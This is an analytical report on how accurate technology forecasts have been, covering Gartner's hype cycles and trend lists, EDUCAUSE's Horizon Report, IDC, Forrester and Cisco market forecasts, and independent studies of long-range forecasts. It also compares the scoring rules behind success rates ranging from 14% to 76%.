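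In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist at Icon Ventures, looked for a retrospective of old hype cycles, found nothing useful and wrote his own, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. He went through all 17 charts for emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 and came to believe that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle", in a passage that *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes. The predictions held up "not that well", according to Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*.

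Mullany also looked at the first chart, from 1995. Some of its technologies, such as object-oriented programming, became so common that people rarely remark on them now. Emergent computing disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition had seemed almost ready, but took decades longer to mature. In 2003 Linden and Fenn still placed desktop speech recognition in the trough, although they thought its use in call centres was further along. Gartner also noticed some important technologies late. Smartphones appeared on the 2006 chart already on the slope of enlightenment, apparently without having been at the peak.

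Mullany thinks the curve seems true because people are surrounded by the technologies that recovered from early disappointment and forget the ones that didn't. The Economist extended his review in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the full curve.

*Picking the ICT technology winners*, by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, seems to point the other way. It analysed 151 technologies from the hype cycles of 2008 to 2017, and *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites it as showing that most technologies pass through all five stages before they win wide acceptance. Ten years of charts probably can't show that, because Gartner allows five to eight years for a normal technology and up to twenty for a slow one. Many of the 151 must have been partway along the curve when the data began or ended.

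The data also come from Gartner's charts, which record where analysts placed a technology, not how many people used it. Analysts who believe in the curve will tend to move technologies along it, so an orderly progression on the charts is weak evidence that adoption happened that way. Mullany's result is harder to attribute to this bias, because he used the same kind of data and still found that the typical technology didn't follow the curve. A weakness of his method is that a technology can disappear from the chart because Gartner renamed it or needed the space, not only because it failed.

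This matters most for a technology in the trough, because its vendors can point to the slope that comes next and tell customers that disappointment is a normal stage on the way to success. If only about a fifth of technologies complete the curve, being in the trough is no evidence that a recovery is coming. A buyer would do better to ask for examples of customers who already get some benefit.

### Generative AI and the trough

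Gartner deserves credit for noticing generative AI early. In August 2024, Goldman recalled in *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (2024) that the term had begun to fill her inbox only two years before, although it had appeared in a Gartner hype cycle report in 2020. Later that month, Gartner published a new chart that put the technology past the peak and heading into the trough, according to BigDATAwire's *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment* (2024).

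*Unveiling the Generative AI boom* (Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez, 2026) tested this placement against public data. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an account from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, lists the indicators used: venture capital investment, startup creation, website traffic, Google searches and media coverage. These should have fallen if people had become disillusioned. Media attention fluctuated, and website traffic dipped between May and September 2023, possibly because universities were on holiday, but overall the researchers found growth rather than a boom and bust.

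That is decent evidence that the public and investors didn't lose interest. It is weaker evidence about companies, which are Gartner's customers. A firm can be disappointed with its pilot project while its staff use chatbots more every month, and none of the five indicators would show the disappointment. Both accounts could therefore be true. Gartner (2026) accepts that investment in AI remains strong but describes the value companies get from it as uneven.

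Gartner can't rely on this defence entirely, because its own guide describes the trough as a time when media interest wanes and the technology is "rapidly discredited". That makes the 2024 placement look doubtful. Still, the researchers call their study exploratory rather than confirmatory, which is more cautious than Esade's summary of it.

The researchers also suggest that generative AI may have bypassed some stages because vendors offered it free to individuals while also selling it to companies. Linden and Fenn had anticipated something like this in their signs of a fast-track technology, which include high value, ease of use, several strong vendors, no need for new infrastructure and a rapid move from consumers to companies. ChatGPT fits this description rather well, apart from the demand for new data centres. However, they also expected such technologies to arrive "without much fanfare",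 which was not true of ChatGPT.

The original forecast has become harder to follow because Gartner now has a separate hype cycle for generative AI. *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* shows large language models as the most mature technology, alongside newer entries such as large reasoning models. Anyone scoring the 2023 label must first decide which of these count as "generative AI". The forecast will probably look accurate if only language models count, but some entries may well miss the date if everything on the new chart is included.

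### Three entries in Gartner's trend lists

Gartner's annual list of strategic technology trends has about ten entries and is much shorter than its hype cycles. *How Well Did Gartner's Predictions Actually Age?* compiles the lists from 2014 to 2026 and paraphrases each entry.

Blockchain, a shared digital ledger that no single party controls, was on four lists in a row, from 2017 to 2020, but not on the 2021 list. In 2017 it was expected to grow from the basis of cryptocurrencies into a platform for new kinds of business. In 2019 it was expected to mature and become more practical. The 2020 entry, "practical blockchain", still described practical value as yet to come, in areas such as supply chains and identity checks.

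A trend can leave Gartner's list because it has failed or because it has become too ordinary to mention. Cloud computing, for instance, no longer needs its own entry. Blockchain's departure looks more like failure, since three years after first listing it, Gartner still described it as not yet in widespread use. But this is an inference from Gartner's wording, and a count of companies that ran blockchain systems would be better evidence.

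The metaverse, a proposed network of lasting 3D virtual spaces for work, shopping and entertainment, was on Gartner's list of strategic trends only once, for 2023. But in August of that year it was missing from the new edition of Gartner's main chart of emerging technologies, the hype cycle, and BigDATAwire asked where it had gone.

Generative AI was on the list for 2022, which Gartner published before the release of ChatGPT. The entry covered systems that learn from existing content and produce realistic text, images, video and code. This is a fair description of what millions of people were soon using, and it is probably the best prediction in the thirteen lists.

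Gartner then left generative AI off its list for 2023, the year the technology dominated the industry, though the list did include "adaptive AI", superapps and the metaverse. Generative AI returned for 2024 as "democratized generative AI". A grader who scores only the listed entries would give Gartner a hit for 2022 and no error for 2023, even though a client who read the lists as they came out might reasonably have concluded that generative AI mattered less in 2023 than in 2022.

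Gartner also brings ideas back under new names, which makes them hard to follow from year to year. Virtual and augmented reality had an entry in 2017. They were then part of "immersive experience" in 2018 and 2019, "multiexperience" in 2020 and "spatial computing" in 2025. The metaverse also overlapped heavily with them. Robots, self-driving vehicles and software assistants were "smart machines" in 2014, "autonomous agents and things" in 2016 and "autonomous things" in 2019. Agentic AI and physical AI, in the lists for 2025 and 2026, cover much of the same ground.

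Some of the new names reflect real changes in the technology, but each makes an old prediction look new. Someone who scored "immersive experience" and "spatial computing" separately could easily miss that Gartner had been expecting much the same thing for eight years.

Gartner left out the threshold and the date, so anyone scoring a list like this has to supply them. Under the most lenient rule, a trend counts as a hit if it was worth exploring. Blockchain, the metaverse and generative AI all pass, and it is hard to think of a well-known technology that would fail.

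A more useful rule counts a listing as a hit if at least 30% of the target audience adopts the technology within five years of its first listing. The 30% threshold comes from the hype cycle's definition of mainstream use. Generative AI probably passes, at least among individual users. Blockchain's five years ended in 2022, and it very likely failed. The metaverse has until 2028 but is heading for a miss, and Gartner's own behaviour suggests little confidence in it. These are three conspicuous cases out of more than a hundred entries, so they don't give a hit rate for the lists. The rule also doesn't count omissions, such as generative AI's absence in 2023.

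### The Horizon Report's moving dates

The Horizon Report avoided much of this ambiguity because it gave each technology a "time to adoption" and defined adoption. The New Media Consortium started the report in the early 2000s, and EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, later took it over. For the 2019 *EDUCAUSE Horizon Report* (Alexander, Ashford-Rowe and colleagues, 2019), a panel of 98 people chose the technologies using a modified Delphi method, in which experts vote in several rounds and see the group's results between rounds. Members placed each technology one year or less, two to three years, or four to five years from mainstream use, defined as adoption by about 20% of institutions.

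The 2019 edition was the first to look back at earlier forecasts, in a section called "Fail or Scale". Tecnológico de Monterrey's *The Horizon Report looks back for the first time* (2019) suggests that this may have been a response to critics such as Audrey Watters, who had charted the history of the report's predictions. Three panel members each wrote about one technology. The dates that they and the 2019 panel give are enough for a year-by-year check:

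| Technology | Report | Time to adoption | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games and gamification | 2012 | 2–3 years | 2014–15 |
| Games and gamification | 2013 | 2–3 years | 2015–16 |
| Games and gamification | 2014 | 2–3 years | 2016–17 |
| Adaptive learning | 2015 | 4–5 years | 2019–20 |
| Adaptive learning, with learning analytics | 2016 | 1 year or less | by 2017 |
| Adaptive learning | 2017 | 1 year or less | by 2018 |
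| Adaptive learning | 2018 | 2–3 years | 2020–21 |
| Augmented and virtual reality | 2016 | 2–3 years | 2018–19 |
| Mixed reality | 2018 | 4–5 years | 2022–23 |
| Mixed reality | 2019 | 2–3 years | 2021–22 |

Three Horizon Reports listed games as two to three years away, and then the reports dropped them. Gamification means using points, levels, quests and other game devices in ordinary teaching. Bryan Alexander, who wrote the essay on it, concluded that games had become a niche tool for a handful of classes in a few departments. He blamed tight budgets, the cost of making games and the fact that most educational games suit only one small part of the curriculum. A game about Israeli-Palestinian politics, for example, may be excellent for a political science class but of no use to a chemistry department.

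Predictions about mixed reality, which combines augmented and virtual reality, were no more accurate. It was predicted to be two to three years away in 2016, and again in 2019.

Adaptive learning software monitors each student's progress and adjusts the teaching to match. The panel's first forecast for it seems to have been better than its second. In 2015 the panel expected adoption in 2019 or 2020. A year later it brought the date forward to 2017 at the latest, and in 2018 it moved it back to 2020 or 2021. Nicole Weber, who reviewed the forecasts, thought the 2018 date was more probable. If she was right, the 2015 forecast was about a year too early and the 2016 forecast at least three years too early. The 2016 report had combined adaptive learning with learning analytics, the use of data about students to improve teaching, so the panel may have been thinking mostly of analytics.

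Weber judged that adaptive learning had neither failed nor become widespread. Half of the institutions in an EDUCAUSE survey were still watching to see whether it would fit their plans. That figure doesn't show how many had adopted it, and none of the three essays compares adoption with the report's 20% threshold. The threshold is also ambiguous. Games may have passed 20% years ago if one class with a game in it counts as adoption by an institution, but they never came close if the whole institution has to use them.

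The essays don't give a hit rate either. They cover only three of many technologies, all three had disappointed, and the reviewers had served on the panel or knew the technology well. But they show that a panel of specialists with a clear definition, several rounds of voting and a chance to revise its forecast every year could still place a technology equally far from adoption year after year. Having vendors on the panel may have made the forecasts worse.

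EDUCAUSE took the criticism seriously. EdSurge's *New ‘Horizon Report’ Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong* (2019) quotes Susan Grajek, a vice president there, who argued that such an exercise is valuable for recognising that today's choices are bets on the future, rather than for predicting it perfectly. Her argument is reasonable, but colleges that expected adaptive learning to be mainstream by 2017 had been given a poor forecast.

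The next year EDUCAUSE stopped publishing the dates. In the *2020 EDUCAUSE Horizon Report, Teaching and Learning Edition*, Brown, McCormack and colleagues (2020) noted that others had called the report's record "fair to middling" and admitted that the time-to-adoption labels had "implied a prediction precision that the project was unable to achieve".

The 2020 report replaces the dates with four scenarios for higher education: growth, constraint, collapse and transformation. It also includes the panel's ratings of each technology on factors such as cost, risk and how willing teachers would be to use it. These ratings may well help a college more than a doubtful date would. Adaptive learning was again among the six chosen technologies, as was extended reality, a broader term that covers mixed reality and related technologies. Without dates, readers can no longer tell whether either is late.

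## Forecasts of sales, users and devices compared with the outcomes

A grader can score a forecast of sales, users or devices by dividing it by the outcome. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, 2 means it was double the outcome, and 0.5 means it was half.

Most of the well-known examples come from lists of failed forecasts. Tech Monitor, for instance, introduces the business of analyst predictions with three failures, by IDC on Windows Phone, Gartner on PC sales and Forrester on advertising. All three forecasts were wrong, but some others from the same period were close, and others were far too low.

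### IDC on smartphones

In March 2011, soon after Nokia announced that it would replace its own Symbian operating system with Microsoft's, IDC forecast each system's share of the smartphone market in 2015. The prediction people remember is that Windows Phone would pass Apple's iOS. MSPoweruser's *IDC Expects Windows Phone To Be No.2 Smartphone OS By 2015* reproduces the full forecast, and Gartner (2016) gives the actual shares for the last quarter of 2015:

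| System | IDC's forecast for 2015 | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Phone | 20.9% | 1.1% | 19 |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 0.2% | over 60 |
| iOS | 15.3% | 17.7% | 0.86 |
| Android | 45.4% | 80.7% | 0.56 |

The forecast for iOS was good, and it was even closer to Apple's share of sales for the whole year, which was 15.9% according to Gartner (2017). The forecast for BlackBerry was worse than the one for Windows Phone, though it rarely appears in lists of failed predictions. IDC expected BlackBerry to slip only slightly from 14.9%, so a forecast of no change would have failed just as badly. For Windows Phone, a forecast of no change would have missed by 4.4 percentage points instead of 19.8.

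IDC seems to have assumed that Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia. It gave Symbian 20.9% of the market in 2011 and almost none in 2015, when it gave Windows Phone the same 20.9%. Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011) quotes a June 2011 update in which IDC made the forecast conditional on Nokia's transition going "smoothly". Redmond Magazine's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011) quotes Larry Dignan of ZDNet, who gave two good reasons to doubt that it would: Nokia wouldn't have many Windows phones to sell until 2012, and customers who left in the meantime might not come back.

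IDC's forecast was conditional on the transition going smoothly. That doesn't excuse the forecast, because whether the transition would go smoothly was the main thing a client needed to know. According to Campbell, IDC repeated the prediction in 2012 but moved the date to 2016. In the last quarter of 2016, Windows had 0.3% of the market and iOS had 17.9%.

### The market that IDC underestimated

Forecasters usually build a number like this from a figure for a base year, an assumed growth rate and a definition of the market. IDC's base was the 303.4 million smartphones that manufacturers shipped in 2010, according to AppleInsider's *IDC predicts Windows Phone will top Apple's iOS in market share*. IDC expected growth of 49.2% in 2011 and then an average of 19.6% a year until 2015:

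303.4 million × 1.492 × 1.196⁴ ≈ 926 million

Gartner counted 1,424 million smartphones sold in 2015, and IDC's implied total was only 65% of that. Sales would have had to grow by an average of about 33% a year after 2011 to reach the actual figure. IDC also overestimated sales of Windows phones. It expected buyers to take about 194 million in 2015, an average of 48 million a quarter, but they bought 4.4 million in the last quarter.

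Other analysts had reportedly underestimated the growth of the mobile phone market for years. *Prediction affliction* (Hartstein, 2016) describes venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's review of forecasts from Gartner, Forrester, McKinsey and Jupiter. In 2002 the firms predicted average growth of 16% a year, and by 2004 the market had doubled. They predicted 12% in 2006 and 10% in 2008, and each time the market doubled again. If each doubling took two years, the ratios of forecast to actual market size were 0.67, 0.63 and 0.61.

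These figures are weaker evidence than IDC's own table. Hartstein gives no unit counts. Three doublings would also be an eightfold increase, which seems too much for total phone sales. The forecasts may well have been too low, but probably not by that much every time.

Forecasters who expected strong growth could still be wrong about which products would grow. According to Hartstein, Gartner predicted in 2009 that Symbian would be the leading mobile operating system in 2012 and that Android would have 14.5% of the market. Symbian phone sales were only 2.2 million in the last quarter of 2012.

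### PC sales in 2009 and advertising in 2018

Gartner's PC forecast was too pessimistic. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, it predicted that PC sales would fall 11.9% that year to 257 million, "the steepest drop in the industry's history", according to *Record 12 pct drop for PC sales in 2009* (2009). Its analyst George Shiffler argued that users were keeping their PCs longer and suppliers were becoming cautious.

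PC sales instead rose 5.2% to 305.9 million by Gartner's count, as Dark Reading's *PC Market Rebounds In Q4* reported. The ratio of forecast to actual sales is 0.84. The growth rate is a better test, because PC sales rarely change much from one year to the next and even a poor forecast will have a ratio fairly close to 1. Gartner missed the growth rate by 17 percentage points with only ten months of the year left, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 5.

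Tech Monitor makes the error look larger by comparing the forecast with Gartner's later report of the strongest growth in seven years. That growth, 22.1%, was for the fourth quarter alone, and Gartner warned in its announcement, as published on Cult of Mac, that the same quarter a year earlier had been very weak.

PC shipments did have a record fall four years later, dropping 10% in 2013 to 315.9 million, which Gartner (2014) called "the worst decline in PC market history". This does not count as a late success for the 2009 forecast, because Gartner had based that forecast on a recession, whereas buyers in 2013 were spending their money on smartphones and tablets. Even after the fall, the industry shipped more PCs than in 2009.

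Forrester's advertising forecast was also too low. MediaPost's *Forrester* (2017) quotes the original wording: "Ad spend will be flat in 2018". Forrester expected this to cause a "painful correction" for advertising agencies and companies that sell advertising technology. It had good anecdotes, such as large brands announcing cuts, but the totals rose:

- **United States:** 4.1%, to $151.7 billion, by the research firm Kantar's measure, according to Mandese (2019), in *U.S. Ad Spending Climbs 4.1%, Essentially Matching GDP Growth In 2018*
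- **United States:** 9.6%, to $212 billion, by the media agency Magna's measure, according to MediaPost's *Magna* (2019)
- **United Kingdom:** 6.3%, to £23.6 billion, according to Tech Monitor
- **70 countries together:** 7.2%, to $552 billion, by Magna's estimate in adobo magazine's *Magna Global Advertising Forecast December 2018 Update*

For the United States the ratio is between 0.91 and 0.96. Forrester's forecast was the same as the "nothing changes" baseline, so it couldn't have beaten that baseline. Predicting that the trend would continue would have been more accurate in Britain, where 2018 was the ninth year of growth in a row. Spending on the midterm elections helped to raise the US total, but Forrester knew in advance when the elections would be held.

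Forrester repeated the idea a year later in *Predictions 2019*, which describes digital advertising as "going through a correction" that was driving down spending. Yet US internet advertising had grown 21.8% in 2018, from $88.3 billion to $107.5 billion, according to IAB (2019), an advertising trade body.

### Fifty billion connected devices

The most widely repeated forecast about the internet of things was that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. It began as a forecast of 50 billion "connections", which Ericsson's new chief executive, Hans Vestberg, presented as the network equipment maker's vision in the press release *CEO to shareholders* (2010). A year later, *The Internet of Things* (Evans, 2011), a white paper for Cisco, another network equipment maker, predicted 25 billion connected devices by 2015 and 50 billion by 2020.

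Evans started from 500 million devices in 2003, a figure that came from a remark by Forrester's chief executive, George Colony, whom IT World Canada quotes. He combined this with research in China that found the internet doubling in size every 5.32 years. The researchers had measured internet routing data, not devices, but the larger problem is that the rule doesn't produce his numbers:

- for 2010: 0.5 billion × 2^(7/5.32) ≈ 1.2 billion
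- for 2020: 0.5 billion × 2^(17/5.32) ≈ 4.6 billion

Evans's figure for 2010 is 12.5 billion devices, ten times what the doubling rule gives. He attributes it to the rapid growth of smartphones and tablets, but manufacturers shipped only about 300 million smartphones in 2010, which explains at most a small part of the extra 11 billion devices. Applied to 12.5 billion, the rule gives about 46 billion in 2020, so the forecast depended mostly on the 2010 estimate, for which Evans cites Cisco itself.

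Cisco (2016) later put the number of devices and connections in 2015 at 16.3 billion. The forecast of 25 billion was about 1.5 times that figure, and IBM's 2012 forecast of a trillion devices by 2015 was about 60 times that figure.

The outcome for 2020 is less certain. Cisco's revised forecast was 26.3 billion, and if that was about right, 50 billion was 1.9 times too high. Connected World's *Did the Predictions Come True?* puts the number at 13 to 14 billion in 2022, which would make the forecast at least 3.6 times too high. The number of devices can't have fallen by billions between 2015 and 2022, so these counts must cover different things. The forecast was probably between two and four times too high.

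### A close forecast from the same company

In June 2011, two months after Evans's paper, another part of Cisco released its yearly forecast of internet traffic, the Visual Networking Index. The forecasts for 2015 in Cisco's *Global Internet Traffic Projected to Quadruple by 2015* (2011) were much closer to the figures that Cisco reported in 2016:

| Measure for 2015 | Forecast in 2011 | Cisco's later figure | Forecast ÷ outcome |
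|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | about 15 billion | 16.3 billion | 0.92 |
| Traffic over the year | 966 exabytes | 870 exabytes | 1.11 |
| Internet users | nearly 3 billion | 3 billion | about 1 |
| Average fixed broadband speed | 28 megabits per second | 24.7 megabits per second | 1.13 |

An exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Cisco supplied both the forecasts and the outcomes, and the outcomes are partly estimates, although Cisco checks them against traffic data from network operators. Still, this is a good record over four and a half years in a fast-growing market. A forecast that traffic would stay at its 2010 level would have been 72% below the 2015 figure, much less accurate than Cisco's.

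Cisco had published forecasts of 25 billion and 15 billion devices for the same year, and the less accurate one became famous. Both came from a company that sold network equipment, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain the difference. The method probably mattered more. The traffic team combined separate forecasts of devices, users and usage, while Evans extended a single curve.

The traffic team was less accurate about video. It expected a million minutes of video to cross the internet every second by 2015, but in 2016 Cisco forecast about the same rate for 2020.

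The traffic forecast also shows how a small error in yearly growth compounds. Cisco put traffic at 20.2 exabytes a month in 2010. After five years:

- at 32% a year, traffic would be 20.2 × 1.32⁵ ≈ 81 exabytes a month
- at 29% a year, it would be 20.2 × 1.29⁵ ≈ 72 exabytes a month

Cisco forecast 80.5 exabytes and later reported 72.5. Overestimating annual growth by about three percentage points made the final figure 11% too high. If Cisco had assumed 42% annual growth, its forecast would have been 117 exabytes, which is 61% too high. A reader who sees only the final figure can't easily tell how much it depends on a few points of assumed growth.

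### How a changed definition can rescue a forecast

IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016) gives two estimates of the number of connected devices in 2016. Gartner's estimate of 6.4 billion excluded smartphones, tablets and computers, while the research firm IHS Markit included them and estimated 17.6 billion. A forecast of 17 billion for that year would have been about 3% below IHS Markit's figure but 2.7 times Gartner's.

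These totals also depend on assumptions about what happens after a sale. Many firms add up annual sales and subtract a percentage for devices that people replace or throw away. Some also use surveys to estimate how many devices ever go online. Bill Morelli of IHS Markit thought owners switched on about 90% of communications devices but connected perhaps only half of the internet-capable gadgets in cars. Changing such a percentage can change the total a lot, even if sales stay the same.

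The definition of a device is just as flexible. After Ericsson lowered its forecast, the wireless consultant Hunn calculated in *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion* that the new number implied 30 to 50 sensors behind each new gateway, the unit that links them to the mobile network. A car, for example, can count as one connection or as several dozen devices, and a forecaster who is short of the target has a reason to prefer the larger count.

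Forrester could try to defend its advertising forecast in a similar way. Kantar's figure of 4.1% growth almost matched the US economy's 4.2%, so advertising was "flat" as a share of the economy. But Forrester had written about "ad spend", and a client who planned for no growth would have been wrong. It is safest to score a forecast with the definition the forecaster used at the time. If that definition is unclear, a grader can try several. The choice makes little difference for PC sales in 2009, because IDC also recorded growth, of 2.3%.

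Vernon Turner of IDC told IEEE Spectrum that in such a young market it was more practical to treat the estimates as a signal than as exact figures. The estimates were right that more things would go online. But Gartner's Peter Middleton said that the projections help companies decide whether to enter a market and investors decide where to put their money. The difference between 15 billion and 50 billion devices matters a great deal for those decisions.

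### Shopping in augmented reality and living in the metaverse

In October 2016, Gartner predicted that by 2020, 100 million consumers would shop in augmented reality, which places digital images over a view of the real world, and 30% of web browsing sessions would take place without a screen. Avondale Business School listed the shopping prediction as "virtual reality", which would make it harder to fulfil because virtual reality replaces the whole view and usually needs a headset.

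Analysts count phone sales every quarter, but there is no equally standard count of people who shop in augmented reality. The prediction that 100 million people would do so may well have come true if looking at a sofa through a phone's camera once counts, since 100 million is only a little over 1% of the world's population. It is much less likely to have come true if shopping means regularly buying things that way.

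For the browsing prediction to be correct, 30% of browsing sessions had to take place without a screen. That might be possible if every spoken question to a smart speaker counts as a session. If a session means visiting websites, the prediction very probably failed.

Gartner's metaverse forecast is harder to read generously. In February 2022 it predicted that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. A quarter of the world's population is about 2 billion people. Cisco expected online gaming to have 1.4 billion users in 2020. Even if every online game counted as part of the metaverse and all those players spent an hour a day in it, the total would still be about 600 million short of Gartner's forecast.

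## Independent studies of technology forecasts, from The Year 2000 to Japan's expert surveys

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology forecasts made by other people. Their studies are generally better evidence than the firms' own grades because the researchers had less to gain from a good result and usually explained their scoring rules. Many of the forecasts looked ten to thirty years ahead, much further than annual predictions do. At these long horizons, the share judged correct ranges from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in scoring rules.

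### A hundred forecasts from 1967

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them to have arrived by the end of the century.

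Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the procedure. Eight reviewers with backgrounds in industry and universities independently gave each forecast one of five ratings:

1. **Bingo:** a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. **Okay:** a good prediction that came true
3. **Not yet:** it might still happen
4. **Oops:** just wrong
5. **What?:** as in "What were they thinking?"

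A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. This rule is stricter than it looks, because a forecast failed if seven reviewers chose "okay" and one chose "not yet", which gave an average of (7 × 2 + 3) / 8 ≈ 2.1. A forecast with one "not yet" could pass only if another reviewer thought it remarkable. However, the only deadline was the end of the century, so an innovation that arrived in 1970 counted the same as one that arrived in 1999.

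The highest-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts direct to homes and "pervasive business use of computers". Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest-rated. Reviewers agreed most about forecasts with a clear meaning and least about vague ones like "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

Hines, the futurist who reviewed his own forecasts for 2025, later graded the same list because Albright's figure was so much lower than the roughly 67% that he and his colleagues had scored. Marking strictly, he found that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by the turn of the century. Another 25% were close, and counting them would have raised the score to 74%. His strict score differs from Albright's by only about four points, compared with a gap of more than 40 between gradings of Kurzweil's predictions. However, Hines knew Albright's result before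 he started.

Kahn and Wiener also gave some idea of how confident they were, which is rare. They wrote that they would probably agree with "about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so the forecasts on the main list should have been likelier still. If they had put 90% on each one, their Brier score would have been

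0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

That is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser admits that they may have meant something like 65–90% for each innovation, but they would still have been overconfident. They also deny in their book that they are trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future, though a list of very likely innovations looks like a set of predictions.

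It is harder to judge whether 45% is a good result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations.

### Whether an event happens, and when

Albright's panel mostly judged whether an innovation had arrived, while Fye and colleagues also tested the predicted date. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), they checked 310 forecasts in a project for the US Department of Defense. Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) gives the success rates under the 30% rule as 38–39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

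The long-range forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them a wider margin of error. A twenty-year forecast could be off by six years in either direction and still count as correct, but most long-range forecasts still fell outside their margin.

Of the nine forecast attributes Fye and colleagues examined, only the time horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the highest number of events that happened, whether or not on time. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Annual predictions usually name a year but rely heavily on expert opinion, the weaker method for predicting timing.

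However, some of the advantage of quantitative methods may come from the subjects they were used on, because the methods weren't assigned at random. People extend trends where trends exist, as with processor speed, and consult experts about other subjects. A 2012 extension of the project collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. According to New Space Economy, forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons were again more accurate, but the analysts couldn't use the recorded attributes to build a model that predicted which forecasts would be right.

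Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it, which seems to conflict with the view that forecasters are systematically too optimistic. But this result may be misleading because a comparison of delays, like average slippage, can easily leave out events that never happened. The scoring method can also turn an ordinary forecast into one that was "too late".

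The second problem is clear in Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis Longterm Forecasts*, a follow-up that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned from the same team. It extended the approach to economics, demographics and other subjects, at horizons of ten years or more. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was about 6% too low, which most people would call rather good. But Mullins treated it as a forecast of the year in which employment would first reach 55.2%. Employment had reached 55% in 1985, five years early, and the rule allowed an error of only 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 years, so the forecast failed.

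A 1975 forecast of which antennas the deep-space communication stations would have in 1985 also failed, because the stations already had them in 1972. Mullins modelled the follow-up on the earlier study by Fye and colleagues. If they handled some forecasts in the same way, that may explain part of the balance they found between early and late errors.

Japan's expert surveys have erred in both directions. About every five years since 1971, the country has asked experts when they expect hundreds of specific developments. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, traces some of these forecasts from one survey to the next. In 1977 the experts expected doctors to have practical means of preventing the spread of cancer cells by 1993. The 1982 survey gave 1999 or 2003, depending on the panel, the 1987 survey gave 2002 or 2005, and the 1992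 survey gave 2007 or 2011. Each time, the expected date was at least fifteen years away, much as games in the classroom stayed two to three years away in the Horizon Report.

By contrast, experts were too pessimistic about cloning. Just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, they predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would become possible in 2015. The surveys report the median answer, which Yokoo notes can hide a minority who predicted correctly.

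### Why the scores run from 14% to 76%

The 76% comes from Kott and Perconti, who were the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from works published from 1991 to 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four ratings for each. Kott and Perconti settled disagreements, giving extra weight to whoever knew the field best. The forecasts' average score was 0.76.

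A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a system that had passed its qualification tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti reasonably chose this rule because armies often don't buy a new weapon in quantity until they need it, so a count of weapons in service would partly measure politics. But the rule makes nearly everything on the list a capability forecast. For example, "Swarms of armed UAVs" (drones) needed only one working example somewhere, whether or not any army relied on them.

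Kott and Perconti's rule also doesn't penalize forecasts that come true early. Peters's novel, with a horizon of 29 years, had robotic vehicles working as scouts. Fye and colleagues allow an error of 30% of the horizon, here 8.7 years, so their window opened in 2011. If a robotic scout had passed its tests in 2005, they would have scored the forecast as a miss, while Kott and Perconti would have scored it as a complete success.

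The forecasts in Japan's surveys can score very differently depending on whether partly realised topics count. IFENG's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey roughly twenty years later. For the 1992 survey, assessors judged 10% of the topics fully realised and 58% partly realised, so the score is either 10% or 68%. Neither figure measures whether the forecast dates were right, because Yokoo and her colleagues found it too difficult to establish exactly when many of the topics had been realised.

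| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as success | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The event fell within 30% of the horizon around the named year | 14% |
| Scored by Albright | 33 years | Reviewers rated it "okay" or better on average | about 45% |
| Scored by Kott and Perconti | 20–29 years | A qualified system existed anywhere by about 2020 | 76% |
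| Japan's 1992 survey | up to about 30 years | Fully realised by about 2010 | 10% |
| Japan's 1992 survey | up to about 30 years | At least partly realised by about 2010 | 68% |

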